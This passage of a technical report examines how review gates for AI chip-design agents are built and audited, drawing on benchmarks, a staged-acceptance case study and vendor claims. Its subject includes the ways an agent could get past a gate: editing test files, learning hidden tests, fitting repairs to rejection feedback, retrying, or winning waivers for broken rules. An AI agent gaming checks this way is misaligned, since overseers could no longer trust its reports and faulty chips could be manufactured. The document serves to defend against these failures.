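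Layout repair is a good example of this. DRC is close to sound for spacing and width because it measures the shapes directly. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, agents repair layouts by adding, changing and moving shapes, and they succeed if no DRC violations remain. The best agent succeeded in 95% of attempts on artificial faults and 55% on faults left over from real design runs. LVS, which checks the connections, is a separate audit and doesn't affect the score, so a repair that removed a violation by breaking a connection would still count as a success.

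Strict equivalence can also rule out changes an engineer wants. A common way to fix a slow path is to split it with an extra register, which makes the result arrive one cycle later. A tool that compares outputs cycle by cycle will reject the new circuit, even though it may be good. *TicTacBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair timing faults, therefore permits extra delay in some tasks and requires identical output timing in the others. Somebody has to decide how much delay the rest of the chip can tolerate, and if the proof is based on the wrong allowance, the tool would accept a chip that doesn't work.

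## What makes a review gate trustworthy?

A review gate turns checker verdicts into a decision about whether a design may go forward. Even with good checkers, a gate can fail if an AI agent can edit the test files, learn what the tests contain, or obtain an exception to a rule it broke. A trustworthy gate prevents all three and keeps a record that lets someone find out later how a bad design got through.

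### One design's way through a gate

Suppose an agent is replacing a multiplier in a chip with a smaller one. It submits only source files. A separate program that the agent can't edit checks the changed files against a list of files the agent may change. If the agent has changed the testbench or the timing constraints, the program rejects the submission. Otherwise, it copies the source into a clean directory, adds its own testbenches and tool scripts, and builds the design from scratch. Altered scripts and old test results in the agent's workspace therefore have no effect.

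The program runs its checks from fastest to slowest and stops at the first failure. Suppose simulation takes one minute and layout takes 20, and 30 of 100 drafts pass simulation. Running both on every draft takes 2,100 minutes, while stopping after a failed simulation takes 700. For each draft, the program records the tool versions, every verdict and a digest of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if their contents change.

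Wang and colleagues used this kind of staged acceptance when ChipArc optimized its encryption accelerator:

| Stage | What ran | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lint, then the benchmark's tests at four number widths | Rejects drafts |
| 2 | Further tests, which also count clock cycles | Rejects drafts |
| 3 | Synthesis and an early estimate of delay | Rejects drafts and measures the rest |
| 4 | Bounded formal comparison with the starting design | Last condition for acceptance |
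| 5 | Layout, with checks of timing and routing | Measures accepted designs |
| 6 | Energy per operation and the fastest possible clock | Measures accepted designs |

A draft also had to beat the best design so far on area and estimated running time. The language model played no part in ranking the drafts or deciding which ones passed. If the formal tool stopped without reaching a result, the draft failed, even though this rule rejects some correct designs.

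Stages 5 and 6 could not block a design, so ChipArc could have accepted an accelerator that failed timing after layout. The final accelerator met timing with 0.51 nanoseconds to spare on a 2-nanosecond clock. A company about to manufacture the chip would also require designs to pass the layout checks.

An audit program later checked 866 acceptance decisions from ChipArc's benchmark runs, using only the stored records, and found that every one followed the rule. This is good evidence that no model got past the gate by persuasion. The audit takes the recorded test results as given, so it doesn't show whether the tests were any good.

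Records also help engineers improve a gate after it fails. When Wang and colleagues found a wrong design that had passed, they tried to turn the input that exposed it into a new test. Such a test might catch only the fault it came from, so they checked whether the tests caught other faults, using a set of processor registers whose testbench had missed 26 inserted faults. They split the faults into two groups and ran the tests built from each group on the faults in the other. Across both groups, the tests caught 24 of the 26 faults.

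### Locked files and unseen conditions

CLOSER-Bench, a benchmark for chip-design agents by Zhou and colleagues, separates the agent from its evaluator more fully. It keeps the testbenches, reference models, tool scripts and compiled programs outside the area the agent may edit. The evaluator rebuilds the design with the original scripts and tests it under conditions the agent has not seen, such as different bus widths, voltages, temperatures and starting points for the layout, or a receiver that makes the sender wait.

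The evaluator multiplies seven results, each either 1 or 0: RTL simulation, equivalence of the RTL and the gates, gate-level simulation, timing, routing, DRC and LVS. One failure makes the score zero, however small or fast the chip is. A design that passes all seven loses points only for missing its targets. If area is the only target and the design is 25% too large, it scores 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The evaluator also audits paths that have no timing limit.

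Zhou and colleagues have tried parts of this in a pilot. Three agents each tried to repair two faults in a block that connects a narrow data bus to a wide one, and all three succeeded both times. Each agent then wrote a testbench for the same block. The evaluator ran each testbench on 17 hidden faulty versions and on the correct design, and gave it a score of zero if it raised any false alarm.

| Agent's model | Successful repairs | Hidden faults its testbench caught |
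|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 2 of 2 | 17 of 17 |
| Big-Pickle | 2 of 2 | 1 of 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2 of 2 | None counted, because it rejected the correct design |

Each agent wrote only one testbench, so the results don't rank the models, but they show why a company shouldn't let an agent write a gate's tests just because the agent is good at repairs. The pilot is not evidence that the full gate works, because the benchmark's main design had only reached routing when the paper appeared, and the comparison of models on complete chip designs had not yet been run.

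### Which defence stops which failure

Held-out tests guard against designs that fit only the tests an agent can see. Yu and colleagues raised this concern about their own system, HORIZON. They recommend giving the agent detailed feedback during repair and using separate, hidden tests for the final decision.

The final tests need limits on feedback too, because an agent can fit its repairs to whatever a rejection reveals. A safer gate returns only "pass" or "fail", allows few attempts, and replaces tests that the agent has learned about. Limiting attempts also reduces how many wrong designs the agent can get through by retrying. But a bare "fail" is hard to act on, so an engineer may have to look at the failure and decide what to tell the agent.

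ChipArc partly does this by limiting the test output its agents see and by stripping test names, long values and expected results from the notes they share between tasks. On the benchmarks, however, the same tests guide the repairs and determine the final decision, so there is no held-out test until the researchers' later audit.

Random tests with new seeds catch designs that pass by luck. The stopwatch that failed on 21 of 40 seeds has a 48% chance of passing one new run. If the gate requires five passes in a row, the stopwatch's chance of getting through drops to about 2%. More seeds don't reveal a fault that the testbench can't trigger, such as one in a configuration it never uses.

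An independent reference model helps when a design and its tests share a misreading of the specification. The model's author should work from the specification without seeing the design. Wang and colleagues simulated a reference to get the expected values for their new tests. They kept only the values that the specification defined, so that a design wouldn't fail for making a different but permitted choice.

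A review gate isn't trustworthy if its tests can't fail, as was the case for six CVDP testbenches. Mutation scores expose such tests. Whenever engineers change the gate, they can run it on a known good design and a set of faulty ones before they trust it again. They also have to count faulty versions that don't build. CLOSER-Bench prohibits silently dropping these, which could make a testbench look better than it is.

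### Waivers

A waiver is a recorded exception that lets a design pass despite breaking a rule. Engineers need waivers because checkers raise false alarms. In the adder example from the Renesas engineers, lint warns that the sum of two 4-bit numbers may not fit in four bits. Earlier logic limits each number to 7, so an engineer can safely waive the warning.

Suppose an agent later changes the earlier logic so that the numbers can reach 15. The line with the addition is the same as before, so the waiver still applies. Now 9 + 9 gives 2, and lint stays silent. The engineer can prevent this by turning the reason for the waiver into a property that the gate checks every time:

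```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) a <= 7 && b <= 7);
```

When the agent changes the limit, this assertion fails and someone has to review the waiver again. For the many waivers whose reasons don't fit on one line, the gate can tie the waiver to digests of the files it depends on and cancel it when any of them changes. The agent may ask for a waiver, but it shouldn't be able to grant one. The same goes for timing exceptions, notes that mark a clock crossing as safe, and comments that turn off lint.

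Waivers are worth rechecking even when someone has considered each one. Bhadra rechecked inserted faults that the GateTruth project had dismissed as harmless and found that at least half of them mattered.

### When a second check adds little

The CVDP testbenches missed 26% of the faults in the ChipArc audit. Suppose a gate adds a second check that also misses 26%. How many faults get past both depends on how much their misses overlap:

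**share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses**

If two checks each miss 26% of faults and their misses are independent, about 7% of faults get past both (0.26 × 0.26). If the second check misses half of the faults that got past the first, 13% get past both. If both checks miss exactly the same faults, 26% get past both, and the second check adds nothing.

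Two checks of different kinds miss fewer of the same faults, as long as both look for the relevant kind of fault. In the ChipArc audit, comparison with a reference exposed far more wrong designs than repeating the original tests with new seeds, probably because a repeated test misses the same kinds of error each time. Design rule checking differs from simulation, but it misses nearly every functional error, so adding it to simulation still leaves about 26% of functional errors undetected.

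Adding checks to a gate raises its false alarm rate, even when the new checks don't reduce the number of missed faults. If each check wrongly rejects 3% of correct designs and the errors are independent, two checks reject about 6% and eight reject about 22%. People then write more waivers, and each waiver can hide a real fault. So a gate with eight overlapping checks can be worse than one with two that detect different faults.

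### The cost of slow checks

Zhou and colleagues ran the complete layout flow on a 96-core machine in 18 minutes for a small processor and 22 minutes for a much larger design. They propose giving an agent a budget of 3, 8 or 20 full layout runs. Twenty runs of the small processor would take about six hours. Yu and colleagues warn that feedback can take days or weeks for larger designs and more exact checks.

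Long waits for full checks encourage developers to accept designs based on quick estimates. Estimates are fine for choosing which drafts to develop further, as in ChipArc, but the full check has to replace them before manufacture. An agent that gets only three layout runs also has fewer chances to find a fault in the layout checks than one that gets a thousand.

### What people add

Human reviewers can ask whether the specification itself is right, which a checker can't do. In VeriThoughts, it took an expert to see that most of the mismatches under review came from errors in the question, not in the AI-written circuit. In the PCBSchemaGen study, an experienced board designer found faults in designs that the automated checker had accepted.

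In both cases, an expert examined a small sample for a study. Reviewers at work have less time. Suppose an agent produces 200 passing designs a week and a proper review takes half an hour. That is 100 hours of review a week, so one reviewer will skim. If 7% of the designs are wrong, the reviewer also sees about 13 good designs for every bad one and can easily start approving them out of habit. None of these studies measured how many faults a tired reviewer misses.

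Reviewers can use their time better by reading what determines the checkers' tests: the properties, the assumptions, the waivers and the differences that a formal tool finds. They can also examine a random sample of accepted designs in depth. If 7% of accepted designs are wrong, a sample of 40 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. A company can learn from this kind of audit how often its gate fails, which it can't learn from the number of designs that pass.

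People in the industry disagree about how long human review will be necessary. On a panel reported in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI's Potential And Limitations In Chip Design*, Thomas Andersen of Synopsys argued that humans must stay in control for quite some time, or companies will build many chips that don't work. Sridhar Boinapally of Intel was less sure, because humans make many errors too. Alex Starr of AMD expected groups of agents to check what a human would check now. That approach depends on the agents making different mistakes, but models often make the same ones.

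The misjudged faults in GateTruth support Boinapally's point. But people's mistakes are a reason to combine human reviewers with checkers, since a person who misses a rare timing fault may still notice that the chip is solving the wrong problem. *Agentic AI and the Future of Chip Design* (Rajendiran, 2026) summarizes another panel, where nobody argued that AI systems would soon send finished chips to the factory entirely by themselves.

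### Commercial agents in 2026

Several makers of chip-design software now offer or plan agents that run long parts of the design process. The following account relies largely on the vendors' own claims, and none of the three gives a false-accept rate.

In July, Synopsys (2026) announced an agent that plans and runs tests and traces failures until it reaches its coverage goal. The company claims that verification with its agents reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster, and with 20% more coverage, than verification without them. Neither figure measures how many bugs the agent misses. Because the agent works from both the specification and the design, it could copy an error from the design into the tests.

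In September, Synopsys followed with Autopilot, a platform for running such agents. The company promises access controls, monitoring and limits on what agents can do while they run, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*. Downing (2026) reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that general availability was due by the end of the year. The agents have "configurable checkpoints", according to Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer*, so the amount of review will probably depend on each customer's settings. In *Teaching Agentic AI to Think Like an Engineer*, Synopsys advises keeping human review wherever mistakes are costly and recording every step an agent takes.

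Siemens claims in *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) that conventional design software checks each of the agent's decisions before the next step begins. Its main example is an overnight job in which the engineer tells the agent to fix any problems alone because nobody will be available. Siemens also promises access controls and audit trails, and *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows* (Hertz, 2026) lists human checkpoints as another claimed feature.

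The overnight job shows where this kind of verification can fail. The agent measures the delay of each standard cell, the small building blocks of a chip, and writes the results into library files that timing tools later rely on. Hertz points out that those tools can't detect a bad entry, so they can pass a chip that is too slow. Suppose a path has 12 gates that each take 0.15 nanoseconds, but the file lists 0.12. With another 0.25 nanoseconds for the registers and a 2-nanosecond clock, the timing report shows 0.31 nanoseconds to spare, when the real path is 0.05 nanoseconds too slow. Siemens has the agent check the library files as well as write them, so the whole result depends on how good that earlier check is.

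Real Intent's agent, Riven, leaves more of the decision to the engineer. According to Design & Reuse's *Real Intent Launches Riven™ Sign-Off AI Agent for 10X Faster Sign-Off*, it ranks violations from lint, clock-crossing and similar checks, and suggests fixes. The engineer accepts or edits a fix and then reruns the original checker, so a bad suggestion has to get past both. The ranking is the weaker point, because an engineer in a hurry may never read a serious violation that Riven ranked near the bottom.

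### Tool standards and the engineer's seal

Safety standards have long dealt with software that might introduce or miss a design error. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has companies classify each tool by whether its errors could affect safety and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch them:

| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that the process prevents or catches it | Tool confidence level |
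|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 |

At TCL2 and TCL3, but not at TCL1, the company has to qualify the tool by producing evidence that the tool is suitable for safety work.

The current edition dates from 2018 and has no specific rules for designs written by language models, but its logic still applies. An AI system that writes RTL for a brake controller could clearly cause a dangerous error, so its TCL depends on how well the review gate catches such errors. With a strong enough gate, the company could classify the AI system as TCL1 and skip qualification. The standard sets no number for "high" confidence, but a testbench that misses a quarter of inserted faults would be weak evidence of it. The company also has to classify the checkers, since they are tools too.

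Qualifying the AI system itself would be harder. One accepted argument for qualifying a tool is that it has worked well in comparable projects, but that evidence applies only to a particular version used in a particular way. If a provider updates its model every few months, each update weakens the evidence.

DO-254, a standard for aircraft electronics, takes a similar approach. It separates design tools, which can introduce errors, from verification tools, which can fail to detect them. If someone independently assesses a tool's output, the tool needs no further assessment. The standard dates from 2000, so it doesn't settle whether a second language model counts as independent of the first. Because models often share errors, a company would need evidence that its two models fail differently.

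Reviews of building designs rely more on a person. In the United States and Canada, the law generally requires a licensed professional engineer to seal the structural plans for large buildings. The seal means the engineer prepared the plans or supervised the work, and takes responsibility for them. Using AI doesn't remove that responsibility, and an engineer who seals AI-made plans after a quick look has not meaningfully supervised the work. Chip and product companies are mostly exempt from these licensing laws, so they usually decide for themselves who must approve a design.
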